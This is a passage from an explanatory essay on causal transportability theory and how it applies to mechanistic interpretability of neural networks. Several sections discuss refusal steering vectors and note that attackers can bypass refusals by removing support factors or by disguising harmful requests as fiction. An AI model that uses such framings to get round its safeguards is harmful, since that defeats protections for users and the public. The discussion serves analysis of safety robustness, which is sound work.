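In one of his examples, X is schooling and W is extra tuition. The tuition makes schooling more effective in the trial population, but in the target population the children who receive it do worse because other children stigmatise them. Suppose b is 1 in both populations, and g is 2 in the trial and −2 in the target. If half the children in the target get extra tuition, a researcher who adjusts for that proportion but assumes the trial's g predicts an average gain of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 points. The true gain is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

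To avoid this mistake, the researcher has to learn something about how the treatment works in the target population. But someone who learns the whole mechanism there can work out the effect without the trial. Philosophers call this the extrapolator's circle. Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised it in 1996 as an objection to animal experiments, and Daniel Steel tried to answer it in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

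Steel's answer, comparative process tracing, is to learn the mechanism in full where that is possible and then to compare only the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in several animal species. Khosrowi sets out the mechanism in animals as a chain,

exposure → X → A → Z → B → E → cancer,

where the letters stand for steps in how the body processes the poison. Suppose that humans are likely to differ from the animals only at Z and E, and that any effect of exposure on cancer has to pass through E. Researchers then need to compare the species only at E. If exposure changes E in humans as it does in animals, no earlier difference has blocked the effect, and nobody has to examine X, A, Z or B in humans.

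This reasoning supports the claim that the poison causes cancer in humans, but not a claim about how much cancer it causes. It also assumes that E leads to cancer in humans. If researchers establish that step in humans, they have the whole path from exposure to cancer and no longer need the animals, but if they infer it from the animals, they need a reason to think it is the same in humans. Julian Reiss, in a 2010 review of Steel's book, questioned whether the aflatoxin research had escaped the circle. The circle seems less damaging if evidence from the target can be partial, because a partial check in humans and a full experiment in animals can together justify a conclusion that neither would justify alone.

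Khosrowi's main objection is that the aflatoxin case was easy. People had already been exposed to aflatoxin, and those exposed were more likely to develop liver cancer. Many of them also had hepatitis B, another cause of the disease, so researchers had to work out which cause was responsible. But policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something that nobody in the target population has yet received. Free bed nets, for example, reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds, but some people use them for fishing. In a region where nobody has a net, researchers cannot tell from survey data how people would use them, and handing out nets to find out would amount to running the trial again.

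He suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately. Researchers can check whether the insecticide kills mosquitoes from the region and ask residents what they would do with a net. Answers to such questions may be unreliable, and they give little idea of the size of the effect. But they can show, before anyone carries out the whole programme, that a necessary step would fail.

### Making the list for a network

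To make this list for a neural network, the researcher starts with the estimand, follows the effect from the altered activation to the score, and writes down what each step requires from other components, the input and the context. The table does this for a vector that makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Its entries are hypotheses to test and have not been established for any model.

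| Kind of factor | What the vector might need | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Later components | Layers that turn the added direction into a refusal | Ablate them one at a time and steer again |
| No substitute | No later layer that cancels the change | Compare the later layers' outputs with and without steering |
| Input features | A request in a language in which the vector works | Translate the same requests |
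| Closeness to the decision | A model that is already nearly undecided | Group prompts by how likely the model was to refuse before steering |
| Context | No system prompt that forbids refusals | Repeat with other system prompts and more earlier turns |

Two of these rows have close parallels in field trials. Deaton and Cartwright describe a programme that gave very poor families livestock, training and other support, with largely positive effects in five of six countries. Another trial, in South India, found no such benefit because the control group could get much the same help elsewhere. An ablation can look harmless for a similar reason, when another layer compensates for the one removed. Deaton and Cartwright also mention trials in which small subsidies had surprisingly large effects on school attendance, perhaps because many families were close to being able to afford it. A steering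 vector of fixed strength may likewise change a model's answer when complying and refusing are about equally likely, but have no effect when complying is much more likely.

Steel's approach helps keep the list short by focusing on factors that are likely to differ in deployment and would change the effect if they did. If every test prompt was in English and users will write in forty languages, language belongs near the top of the list. When the output is hard to score and the whole effect passes through a late layer, researchers can also save work by checking whether steering still changes that layer on a new kind of prompt before they pay people to grade long replies.

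In the toy network from the first section, setting unit A to 1 changes the output only if unit B is 0, so "B is 0" is a support factor. B was 0 for 90% of the test inputs but only 10% of the deployment inputs, so the average effect fell from 0.9 to 0.1. A researcher who had listed the support factor could have predicted this fall by counting the deployment inputs where B is 0, but could not have predicted it from the test average alone.

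Finding support factors is much easier in a network than in a field trial. A child either gets a contract teacher or does not, so no trial can observe the effect on that child, and researchers have to compare groups. A network can process the same input with and without the intervention, using the same random draws if there are any, so researchers can measure θ for every input they try. They can sort the inputs by the size of the effect, look for features that the inputs with large effects share, and then change those features to check whether they matter. The last step is necessary because features often occur together, like "doctor" and "male" in the translation example.

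Copying the model also avoids the small samples that were a problem with Kenya's groups of four schools. Testing every combination of four yes-or-no factors takes 16 conditions, and researchers can run thousands of prompts in each. The deployed model has the same weights as the one in the laboratory, so its components respond to the same activations in the same way, which no one could assume of pupils in two countries. This guarantee does not apply to a simplified causal account of the network, because the account may leave out something that varies between the two sets of inputs. The section on drawing a network's selection diagram explains how the extrapolator's circle changes when researchers have the weights.

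Even when experiments are easy to run, the list can be incomplete, because twenty yes-or-no factors have more than a million combinations and researchers can vary only the factors they have thought of. They also can't learn from a copy of the model what its users will write. Those users can react to the safeguard, much as Kenya's teachers' union reacted to the national programme. If a developer relies on a steering vector to produce refusals, attackers will look for prompts that remove one of the vector's support factors. A list that was accurate before release can therefore become outdated without any change to the weights.

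## Using selection diagrams to decide whether an effect transports

The right correction for predicting an effect in a new setting depends on the effect's support factors, how they are connected, and why they differ between the two settings. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a method for working out this correction from a graph. In their setup, researchers can run experiments in a source population but can only observe the target population. For a neural network, the source would be the test distribution, and the target would be a deployment distribution that researchers can log but not experiment on.

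Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, complain that most earlier work on the subject listed threats, meaning things that could go wrong when a result is applied in a new setting. They argue that listing threats looks prudent, while stating the assumptions under which a result would carry over invites criticism of those assumptions. They aim to state these assumptions, which they call licences to transport.

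### One trial in Los Angeles, three predictions for New York

Suppose researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y in each age group z. They want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. Write P for probabilities in Los Angeles and P\* for probabilities in New York. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, then

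P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

The trial supplies the first factor, the probability of outcome y among people of age z when all of them get treatment x. New York's population statistics supply the second, so nobody has to run a trial there. The average effect is the formula's value with the treatment minus its value without it. The trial must include every age group that lives in New York, or the first factor will be missing for some ages.

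Now suppose that neither city recorded age, and that Z is language skill, which tends to rise with age but does not itself affect the treatment or the outcome. The researchers notice that New Yorkers have more of it. Whether the Los Angeles result applies unchanged depends on the reason. It does if New Yorkers learn the skill at a younger age and the two cities have the same mix of ages, but not if New Yorkers have more skill because they are older, since age affects how people respond to the treatment.

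Suppose, using invented numbers, that the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among the young and 30 among the old. Half the people in Los Angeles are old, so the average effect there is 20 points. In Los Angeles, 20% of the young and 60% of the old have high skill, or 40% overall, compared with 50% in New York. If New Yorkers differ only in learning earlier, the effect there is also 20 points. If skill depends on age exactly as it does in Los Angeles, 75% of New Yorkers must be old, and the effect is 25 points. A researcher who put skill into the formula in place of age would predict 20.8 points, which is wrong in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that data on skill, treatment and outcome cannot show which explanation is right, because telling them apart requires data on age, which nobody measured.

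In the third version, Z is a biomarker that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the disease, as cholesterol does for heart disease. The two populations could even be the same city at different times. Once a trial has shown that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers start selling other ways to lower it, and the drug may then change people's cholesterol by a different amount than it did in the trial. Weighting by the overall distribution of cholesterol, P\*(z), would be a mistake because the drug itself shifts that distribution. The right weights come from people who receive treatment x:

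P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x).

Researchers can estimate P\*(z | x) by observing people who already take the drug, provided that no hidden factor influences both whether people take it and their cholesterol. If one does, researchers can run a second trial in the target population that measures only cholesterol. This costs more than observation, but they don't have to measure heart disease.

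### Marking where two settings may differ

In all three versions, a trial recorded X, Y and Z, and Z is distributed differently in the target. The versions differ only in their causal assumptions, so the method needs a way to state those assumptions.

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A dashed arc between two variables means that something unmeasured may affect both. A selection diagram is a causal diagram that both settings share, with extra nodes, labelled S, that mark where the settings may differ. The researcher draws an arrow from an S node to a variable V whenever the settings might differ in the function f_V that determines V (f_V ≠ f_V\*) or in the distribution of its background factors U_V (P(U_V) ≠ P\*(U_V)). Moving from Los Angeles to New York then amounts to changing S from s to s\*, so P\*(y | do(x)) can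 be written as P(y | do(x), s\*).

For the age example, the selection diagram is

S → Z, Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y,

where the arrow from Z to X reflects that older people seek treatment more often outside the trial. In the language example, age points to skill, treatment and outcome. S points to skill if New Yorkers learn earlier, and to age if they are older. In the biomarker example, treatment points to the biomarker, both of them point to the outcome, and S points to the biomarker.

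An arrow from S to a variable means only that the way the variable gets its value might differ between the two settings. Leaving the arrow out is a stronger assumption, because the researcher is then claiming that the variable gets its value in the same way in both. In the age example, the prediction for New York depends on the missing arrow from S to Y, which means assuming that nothing relevant to the outcome differs between the cities apart from age, including income, air quality and the standard of the hospitals. A researcher who draws an S node for every variable allows every mechanism to differ, and so can learn nothing about New York from the trial. A sensible way to draw the diagram is to start with an S node for every variable and remove one only when there is a reason to.

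### Blocking the paths from S to the outcome

Whether a difference between the settings matters now depends on the paths that connect S to Y. In a chain, A → B → C, or a fork, A ← B → C, A and C are usually related, but conditioning on B, which means looking only at cases with the same value of B, removes the relation. B then blocks the path. Where two arrows meet, as in A → B ← C, the path is already blocked, and A and C are unrelated along it unless we condition on B or on something B affects. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but if you know that at least one coin landed tails, learning that the first landed heads tells you that the second landed tails. A set of variables d-separates S from Y if conditioning on the set blocks every path between them. S and Y are then independent, given that set, in every model that fits the diagram.

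An effect is directly transportable if it is the same in both settings. To test for this, the researcher deletes all arrows into X, because the intervention overrides whatever normally determines the treatment, and checks whether S is now d-separated from Y. A diagram in which S points only to X always passes. For instance, New Yorkers might take the drug more often than people in Los Angeles, but that doesn't change what the drug does.

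The test also explains the language example. If S points to skill, the path to the outcome is S → skill ← age → Y. Two arrows meet at skill, so the path is blocked and the average effect transports directly. But conditioning on skill opens the path. A New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skill are likely to differ in age, so the effect among people with a given skill level can differ between the cities even though the average effect is the same.

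An effect is trivially transportable if researchers can work it out by observing the target alone, without the trial. In the diagram X → Y ← S, with nothing hidden that affects both X and Y, the effect in New York is P\*(y | x), the outcome among New Yorkers who happened to get treatment x.

Reweighting is for cases where the effect differs between the settings but measured variables account for the difference. A set Z is S-admissible if, once the arrows into X are gone, X and Z together d-separate S from Y. If the treatment does not affect any variable in Z, the transport formula follows in two lines:

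P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s\*) P(z | do(x), s\*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

The first line divides New Yorkers into groups by z. In the second line, s\* disappears from the first factor because Z is S-admissible, and do(x) disappears from the second factor because the treatment cannot change z. In the age example, age blocks the only remaining path from S to the outcome, so the formula is valid. In the language example, if S points to age, adjusting for skill does not block the path S → age → Y, so the formula is not valid for skill.

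### When the treatment changes the variable

If the treatment affects Z, as in the biomarker example, the second factor stays as P\*(z | do(x)). This is itself a causal effect in the target population, so the researcher has to ask whether it transports as well. Pearl and Bareinboim turn this into a recursive rule. The effect of X on Y transports if any of the following holds:

- It is trivially transportable.
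- There is an S-admissible set Z for which the effect of X on Z transports.
- There is a set W that blocks every path between X and Y, and the effect of X on W transports. Researchers can then estimate P\*(y | w) by observation.

The second condition applies to the biomarker. Z is S-admissible, so P\*(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | do(x), z), which the trial measured. Since nothing hidden affects both the treatment and the biomarker, P\*(z | do(x)) equals P\*(z | x). Multiplying these two terms gives the formula used above.

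Longer diagrams need several rounds. Take the chain X → W → Z → Y, where S points to Z and hidden factors may affect both X and W, and both X and Y. Z is S-admissible, so the researcher needs the effect of X on Z. W blocks every path between those two, so the researcher needs the effect of X on W. S has no influence on W, so that effect is the same in both settings. The result is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P(w | do(x)) P\*(z | w).

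Each round moves closer to X, so the procedure always ends. The formula also shows which data to collect. Here the trial must measure how the treatment affects W and how the outcome depends on Z under treatment. In New York, researchers need to observe only how Z depends on W. In a larger example with two selection nodes, Pearl and Bareinboim use the formula to show that researchers don't need to measure two of the variables in either place.

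### A diagram in which nothing transports

*Transportability of Causal Effects* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives the smallest selection diagram in which the effect of X on Y cannot be transported. In it, X affects Y, a hidden variable U affects both, and S points to Y.

They prove that no formula can work by constructing two models that agree on all the available data and disagree about the answer. In both, U is a fair coin toss that comes out as 0 or 1, and people left to themselves choose X = U. In Los Angeles, Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ. The models part ways in New York:

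- In the first model, Y is 1 exactly when X and U are equal.
- In the second model, Y is always 1.

The two models are identical in Los Angeles, so the trial there gives the same result under both. Observing New Yorkers doesn't distinguish the models either, because New Yorkers choose X = U, which makes Y equal to 1 for everyone under both. But if someone set X to 1 for all New Yorkers, Y would be 1 for half of them in the first model and for all of them in the second.

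The trial shows how the treatment works in Los Angeles, but the arrow from S to Y means that it might work differently in New York. Observations from New York do not reveal the treatment's effect there, because U affects both who gets treated and what happens to them. If S did not point to Y, the effect would be directly transportable, and without U it would be trivially transportable.

An effect can also fail to transport when S does not point to the outcome. For example, if S points to a biomarker on the path from treatment to disease, and a hidden variable affects both the treatment and the biomarker, the effect on the disease does not transport. In general, transport fails because of a structure that Bareinboim and Pearl call an s-hedge. This is roughly a group of variables linked by hidden common causes, with the treatment inside the group and a selection node pointing to the part of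 the group downstream of the treatment.

### What a negative verdict means

The recursive rule can miss effects that do transport. Bareinboim and Pearl's 2012 paper includes a diagram for which the rule finds no formula although one exists. Their complete method, which finds a formula whenever one exists, uses the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. Each rule applies when the diagram has a certain d-separation. An effect transports if and only if these rules can turn P(y | do(x), s) into an expression in which S never appears in the same term as do, since a term with both would require an experiment in the target. Terms with do but no S come from the trial, and terms with S but no do come from observing the target.

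This criterion does not specify which rules to apply, or in what order. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) describes a procedure called sID that decides in every case whether an effect transports. It splits the diagram into groups of variables linked by hidden causes and checks whether the effect within each group is trivially or directly transportable. It either returns a correct formula or stops at a structure called an s-hedge, which means that no formula exists.

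A negative verdict means that two models fit the diagram and all the data from both settings but imply different effects in the target, so neither a cleverer derivation nor more data of the same kind will help. The researcher needs either a new kind of data, such as a measurement of the hidden variable, or a stronger assumption, such as a reason to remove an S node. The effect may still be the same in the target, but the assumptions do not guarantee it.

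The verdict also depends on the weak assumptions behind selection diagrams, which allow any variable to modify any effect. Pearl and Bareinboim describe this as a worst-case analysis. If, for unmeasured reasons, 30% of untreated patients die in New York but only 20% in Los Angeles, S must point to the outcome. If hidden factors also influence who gets treated, the verdict is that the effect does not transport. But if the drug lowers the risk by 5 percentage points whatever the patient's starting risk, the trial's estimate of 5 points is correct for New York too. Selection diagrams cannot express this kind of assumption, so researchers willing to make it can transport more than the diagram allows. They would have to justify assuming that the effect is constant in percentage points rather than as a ratio, since it cannot be both when starting risks differ.

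Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* that the classical theory gives researchers nothing to act on in two situations. The first is when the effect is not transportable. The second is when it is transportable but there are no data from the target, so the formula contains quantities, such as P\*(z), that nobody has measured. A developer who has not yet released a model is in the second situation. Both this paper and *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) aim for bounds rather than an exact answer, an approach covered in the section on calculating the effect under deployment inputs.

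### Several sources and reused parts

Two trials can sometimes do together what neither can do alone. Suppose a drug affects a disease both directly and through a biomarker, and hidden factors influence who takes it, their biomarker levels and their risk of disease. City A matches the target except in how the disease develops, and city B matches it except in how the biomarker responds to the drug. Neither city's trial is enough, because each diagram has an S node in a place that causes trouble. But researchers can take the biomarker's response from A and the rest from B:

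P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_B(y | do(x), z) P_A(z | do(x)).

This works as long as no hidden factor affects both the biomarker and the disease. Bareinboim and Pearl extended the theory to several sources in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, and in *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments* they proved completeness for the case where researchers can run only some experiments in each source. More recently, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts every source's possible differences from the target into one collective selection diagram, so that an agent can use the sources to choose interventions in the target.

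The theory so far compares each variable with its counterpart in the other setting. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) considers cases where the target reuses a mechanism in a different place. In its first example, all variables are digits. The source computes Y as X₁ − X₂ and the target computes it as X₃ − X₂, both modulo 10 and with some noise. Y depends on different variables in the two settings, so the earlier theory does not justify transport, and no set of the X variables predicts Y in the same way in both. But both settings use the same operation. A researcher who knows this can learn noisy subtraction from the source, apply it to X₃ and X₂, and predict Y in the target without any target examples.

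The same idea extends to chains of operations. In another example, the source has three variables, which compute the maximum of two numbers, the minimum, and a difference. The target computes the greatest common divisor, which no source variable does. But repeatedly taking the maximum and minimum and subtracting gives the greatest common divisor, so a researcher can assemble the target's mechanism from parts learned in the source. Instead of S nodes, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim use a table that records whether each step in the target might work differently from each step in the source.

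They also show that, without such a table, an algorithm can use some labelled examples from the target to test many candidate combinations of source mechanisms and keep the one that predicts those examples best. With n examples, this is quick if a combination no longer than roughly the cube root of n is enough, so eight times as many examples allow a combination about twice as long. These results concern predicting Y from observed inputs, not the effect of an intervention, and they assume no hidden common causes. The results suggest that, in a network that applies one operation to many kinds of input, a mechanism can carry over even when its inputs have changed.

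### The knowledge the method requires

An obvious objection is that researchers rarely know where two settings differ, and that if they did, they would have little trouble predicting the effect. Deaton and Cartwright raised a version of this objection in their 2018 article on randomised trials. Following the economist Seán Muller, they argued that Pearl and Bareinboim's method requires a complete and correct account of the causal structure, so trials lose their advantage of needing little prior knowledge once their results are applied elsewhere.

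Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, replied that selection diagrams require knowledge of how populations differ, whereas randomisation removes the need to know why some people take a treatment and others don't. Those reasons may be entirely mysterious, but researchers may know a good deal about the differences between populations. In his example, researchers have some control over who enters a trial, so they can make informed assumptions about how participants differ from everyone else.

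He also appealed to completeness. If the theory shows that a conclusion needs some assumption, no other method can reach that conclusion without the assumption or a substitute for it, so objecting that the assumptions are too strong is no argument for a different method. He even called the problem of generalising results "solved".

In *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, Deaton and Cartwright (2018) answered that they were happy to recommend the method, with caveats. They pointed out that a researcher who knows some of the differences must also know that everything else relevant is similar. They quoted Pearl and Bareinboim's own statement that a missing selection node stands for an assumption. The theorems establish which facts would have to hold for a prediction to be correct, but Deaton and Cartwright wanted to know what would justify believing those facts. In their view, that takes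 a web of theory and evidence of many kinds, which no formal system can replace. They also noted that the diagrams exclude causes that run in both directions, as when supply and demand together determine a price.

Pearl is right that leaving the diagram undrawn doesn't avoid the assumptions. Someone who applies the Los Angeles result to New York without adjustment has assumed that no difference between the cities matters, which is a stronger assumption than most selection diagrams encode. The method also requires less than "complete" knowledge. A researcher needs to know which variables affect which, but not the form or strength of any effect, and can add an S node wherever they are unsure whether the populations differ.

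His recruitment example is weaker because it concerns differences that researchers created, which he and Bareinboim explicitly set aside in their 2014 paper to deal with differences that arise naturally. No one designed the differences between New York and Los Angeles or has a full list of them, so Deaton and Cartwright have the better case on this point. Completeness shows that a set of assumptions is needed, not that any of them is true, so only the mathematical part of the problem can fairly be called solved. Interpretability falls in between, because researchers know how they wrote the test prompts but do not write the deployment prompts.

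Pearl and Bareinboim defended the method more modestly in 2014. They conceded that it requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram, though of a similar kind, and argued that even researchers who lack this knowledge benefit from seeing what is missing and how much the conclusion depends on it. Khosrowi's example of extra tuition, which carries a stigma only in the target population, illustrates this benefit and its limit. Researchers who suspect the stigma will draw an arrow from S to the outcome, and the reweighting formula that gave the wrong prediction will no longer follow from the diagram. The diagram doesn't help if the stigma never occurs to them, because they will omit the arrow and make the same mistake.

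Data can sometimes be used to find S-admissible sets without a diagram. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2025), in *Transportability without Graphs*, compare the outcome under treatment in the source trial, P(y | do(x), z), with the outcome among people in the target who happened to get the treatment, P\*(y | x, z). If the two match for some set Z, then Z probably accounts both for the differences between the populations and for any hidden influence on who gets treated. The two sources of error could also cancel exactly, but the method assumes they don't. Lelova and colleagues prove that if a suitable set exists, there is one within the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that contains everything the data can contribute to predicting the outcome, which keeps the search manageable. In simulated and partly simulated data, the method detected when effects did not transport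 and improved the estimates when they did.

The method works only when observations from the target would have been enough to find the effect, had anyone known which variables to adjust for. If a hidden factor still influences who gets treated after adjustment for a set of variables, the comparison fails and the method returns no answer, even if that set is S-admissible and the trial's results would transport. The method also needs people in the target who have already received the treatment, so it could not predict the effect of free bed nets in a region where nobody has one.

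## Drawing the selection diagram of a neural network

Drawing a selection diagram for two cities is hard because nobody has a full list of the ways they differ. Drawing one for a neural network is much easier, because if the deployed model has the same weights as the one in the laboratory, every function inside it is the same and only its inputs can differ.

Take an input X, an internal quantity H that the experimenter sets, and an output Y. The network computes

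H = f_H(X), Y = f_Y(X, H, U),

where U is the random draw used to pick words. X appears in f_Y as well as f_H because part of the input's influence on the output bypasses H, for instance through other attention heads. The weights determine f_H and f_Y, and a random number generator works the same way everywhere, so H and Y don't need an S node. X does, because users write different things from researchers. The selection diagram is therefore

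S → X, X → H, X → Y, H → Y.

The intervention do(H = h) overrides f_H, which removes the arrow from X to H. The only path left from S to the output is S → X → Y, and conditioning on X blocks it. X is therefore S-admissible, and

P\*(y | do(h), x) = P(y | do(h), x).

In other words, the intervention has the same effect on a given input in deployment as it had in the test. Setting H cannot change the input, so the average follows from the reweighting formula:

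P\*(y | do(h)) = Σ_x P(y | do(h), x) P\*(x).

The argument also holds for steering, which adds a vector to H instead of replacing its value, because f_H(x) + αv is the same function of x in both settings.

Hidden common causes, which prevented transport in some of the earlier diagrams, are not a problem here, because anything H and Y have in common comes from X, which the experimenter can record completely. X must then include everything the model receives, such as the system prompt, earlier turns and web search results. The deployed software must also use the same sampling settings as the test. A higher temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, changes f_Y and would require an S node at Y. An outcome that depends on people, such as whether a user follows the model's advice, would also require one.

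### New inputs and the need for a summary

The formula requires the effect on every input that occurs in deployment, but the test will have covered almost none of them. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. The missing condition is known in causal inference as overlap, which means that every kind of input found in deployment also occurs in the test distribution. Overlap fails almost completely if each exact string of text counts as a separate kind.

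Researchers therefore have to group inputs by some summary Z, such as their language or length, and assume that what they learned about a group applies to its new members. Let R be the rest of the input, everything that Z leaves out, and let τ(z, r) be the effect on an input with summary z and remainder r. The average effect among test inputs with summary z is

E_P[τ | z] = Σ_r τ(z, r) P(r | z).

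The average among deployment inputs with the same summary has P\*(r | z) in place of P(r | z). Someone who reweights by Z uses the test average for both. This is safe if either of these conditions holds:

- **Screening off:** τ(z, r) is the same for every r, so the rest of the input makes no difference to the effect once Z is known.
- **Same remainder:** P\*(r | z) = P(r | z), so inputs with the same summary are the same mixture in both settings.

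Each condition can also hold for only part of R, so that some parts have no influence on the effect and the others have the same distribution. If some part of R meets neither condition, the prediction can be right only by luck. Pearl and Bareinboim give the same expression for language skill in New York, with skill as Z and age as R.

The box questions that Rai and colleagues studied show how a summary can fail in a network. Suppose that 90% of a researcher's prompts ask about the first item in the list and 10% ask about the eighth. The first-item circuit's faithfulness was 0.93 on first-item questions and 0.27 on eighth-item questions, so its average over the researcher's prompts is 0.86. If users ask about the two items equally often, the average in deployment is 0.60. A researcher who used the task as Z would predict 0.86 for deployment, since every prompt is a box question in both settings.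 Adding the item's position to Z corrects the prediction. Rai and colleagues also found that transfer weakened steadily as the positions got further apart, so the effect of position seems to be gradual.

A good score on a varied dataset doesn't show that the task is an adequate summary. Researchers searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and box questions in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The circuit's faithfulness score was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The search on the mixture had merged two mechanisms, which the merged circuit's scores didn't reveal.

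To address this, Rai and his co-authors derive the groups from the network itself. They estimate how much each connection contributes to the model's answer on each prompt, cluster the prompts by these estimates, and search for a circuit for each cluster. The resulting circuits differed in which prompts they worked on. Rai and his co-authors treat the clusters as hypotheses about which prompts share a mechanism, which seems right, but the cluster a prompt belongs to is also a candidate for Z. A researcher with a log of deployment prompts could assign each one to a cluster and count how many fall in each.

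The same question arises for model editing, where researchers change a few weights to alter a fact the model reports. Edits can stop working when someone rephrases the question, which means wording belonged in Z. Joshi and colleagues regard such failures as the predictable result of unexamined assumptions about transport. They list as an open question whether the theory could predict which prompts an edit will cover before anyone makes the edit.

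### What a causal account contributes

Surface features such as language and length are easy to measure, but we have little reason to expect them to screen off everything else. A causal account can provide a better summary of the input by identifying the internal variables through which the input affects the output.

In one possible account of the box task, the network first works out the box's position in the list and then copies the item at that position. Let H be the heads that do the copying and Z the position. If this account is right, the input affects the result only through Z, so conditioning on Z blocks the remaining path from S to the output, S → X → Z → Y. The names of the boxes and objects make no difference, so for lists of eight items, eight measured effects, one for each position, cover every possible prompt, including prompts with names that weren't in the tests. The ablation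 also leaves Z unchanged, because the network works out the position before it copies anything, so the researcher can use the simple reweighting formula.

The weights already guarantee that the effect on each input is the same in testing and deployment, with or without an explanation. Understanding the mechanism helps with transport mainly when it reduces an enormous set of inputs to a small number of cases that the test has covered.

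The claim that the input acts only through Z is itself a mechanistic finding, and researchers have checked it only on test inputs. They know that τ(z, r) did not vary with r over the remainders they tried. If the objects in their prompts were all common English nouns, they don't know whether the same holds for chemical formulas or lines of code. They could settle this by testing the claim on deployment inputs, but if they could do that, they could also measure the effect there directly.

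This is the extrapolator's circle again, but with a different unknown. Researchers who experiment on animals don't know the mechanism in humans. Researchers who study a neural network have the mechanism in the form of the weights, but they don't know whether their short account of it stays accurate on inputs they haven't seen.

Having the weights reduces this circularity, though, because researchers can make up inputs that no user has sent. Researchers studying aflatoxin can't create new kinds of humans to test a theory. With a model, they can hold the position fixed, replace the nouns with formulas, code or nonsense, and check whether the effect of the ablation changes. If it does, the account is wrong or Z is incomplete. An unchanged effect is evidence only for the kinds of variation they thought to test. Two candidates for Z can also pass every such check if they always occur together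 in the prompts, as "doctor" and "male" did in the translation example.

### How abstraction moves the S node

A causal account omits most of the network, and the omitted parts can change where the S node belongs. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) give an insurance example in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. Two companies sell three plans, two cheap and one expensive. Claims succeed 90% of the time under one cheap plan and 10% under the other. Among customers with cheap plans, 80% at company 1 have the one with the 90% success rate, compared with 20% at company 2.

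An analyst now treats the two cheap plans as one category, "a cheap plan". With a cheap plan, the chance that a claim succeeds is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at company 1 and 0.26 at company 2. The company affects claims only through the plan in the detailed model, but in the simplified model it also seems to affect them directly, so the diagram needs a new arrow from company to claim.

The analyst has broken what *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) calls the abstract invariance condition, under which an abstraction may group two values together only if they have the same downstream effects. This is close to the screening-off condition on Z, because both require that the discarded detail make no difference. When that detail does make a difference, Xia and Bareinboim turn it into a background variable, add the arrows this requires, and prove that the ordinary rules for identifying causal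 effects apply to the new diagram.

Now suppose that the analyst doesn't record the company either and wants to carry the result to another region. The success rate under a cheap plan is 0.50 if the companies have equal numbers of customers, but 0.62 in a region where company 1 has three-quarters of them. Every plan works exactly as before, and in the detailed diagram S points only to the company. But the simplified account leaves out the company and the two kinds of cheap plan, so they become background factors that affect the claim variable. Because these factors have a different distribution in the new region, S has to point to the claim.

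The same thing happens in a network. Suppose an account of refusal has two variables, "the model has detected a harmful request" and "the model refuses", and an experimenter sets the first by patching in activations from a harmful donor prompt. With the same numbers as the insurance example, the model refuses 90% of the time if the donor is bluntly worded and 10% of the time if it is disguised as fiction. If 80% of the experimenter's donors are blunt, detecting harm leads to refusal 74% of the time. If only 20% are blunt, as in deployment, where attackers disguise their requests, the figure is 26%. To someone who has only the two-variable account, the rule linking detection to refusal seems to have changed, although the weights are identical.

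Omitting a common cause does more damage. The topic of a request might affect both whether the model detects harm and, by a separate route, whether it refuses. If an account omits the topic, its two variables have a hidden common cause, and the S node that pointed to the input now points to the refusal as well. The smallest diagram in which no effect transports, described in the previous section, has these same features. An effect can therefore transport exactly in the network's full diagram but fail to transport in a summary that looks faithful.

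A researcher therefore cannot leave S nodes off a simplified account just because the weights are identical. The researcher can remove an S node by adding the missing features (here, the wording and the topic) back to the account, or by giving a reason to think that their distribution will be the same in deployment.

### When the weights change

The deployed model sometimes differs from the one researchers studied. A company may fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or quantise it (store the weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation). Each component whose weights have changed needs its own S node. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, and a diagram with an S node on every component supports no predictions. If fine-tuning changes only a few layers, the other components still compute the same functions, though they may receive activations they never received before.

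This sounds worse than it is, because researchers often have both versions of the model and can repeat the experiment on the original test prompts. Write τ_W(P) for the average effect with weights W on inputs P, and put a star on the deployment version of each. The total change splits into two parts:

τ_W\*(P\*) − τ_W(P) = [τ_W\*(P) − τ_W(P)] + [τ_W\*(P\*) − τ_W\*(P)].

The first bracket is the change due to the weights, which researchers can measure in the laboratory. The second is the change due to the inputs, which is the problem they already had. An outside researcher who can access a model only through a company's servers can measure neither, and may not know when the weights have changed.

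How fine-tuning changes a model's circuits seems to depend on how much the model has to learn. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits by adding components. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that those studies used tasks the models were already good at. They chose arithmetic and other math tasks that the models did badly at first, and extracted circuits at successive stages of training. The circuits mostly kept their components, but the connections between components changed at two to three times the rate of the components themselves. These connection changes were concentrated in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little.

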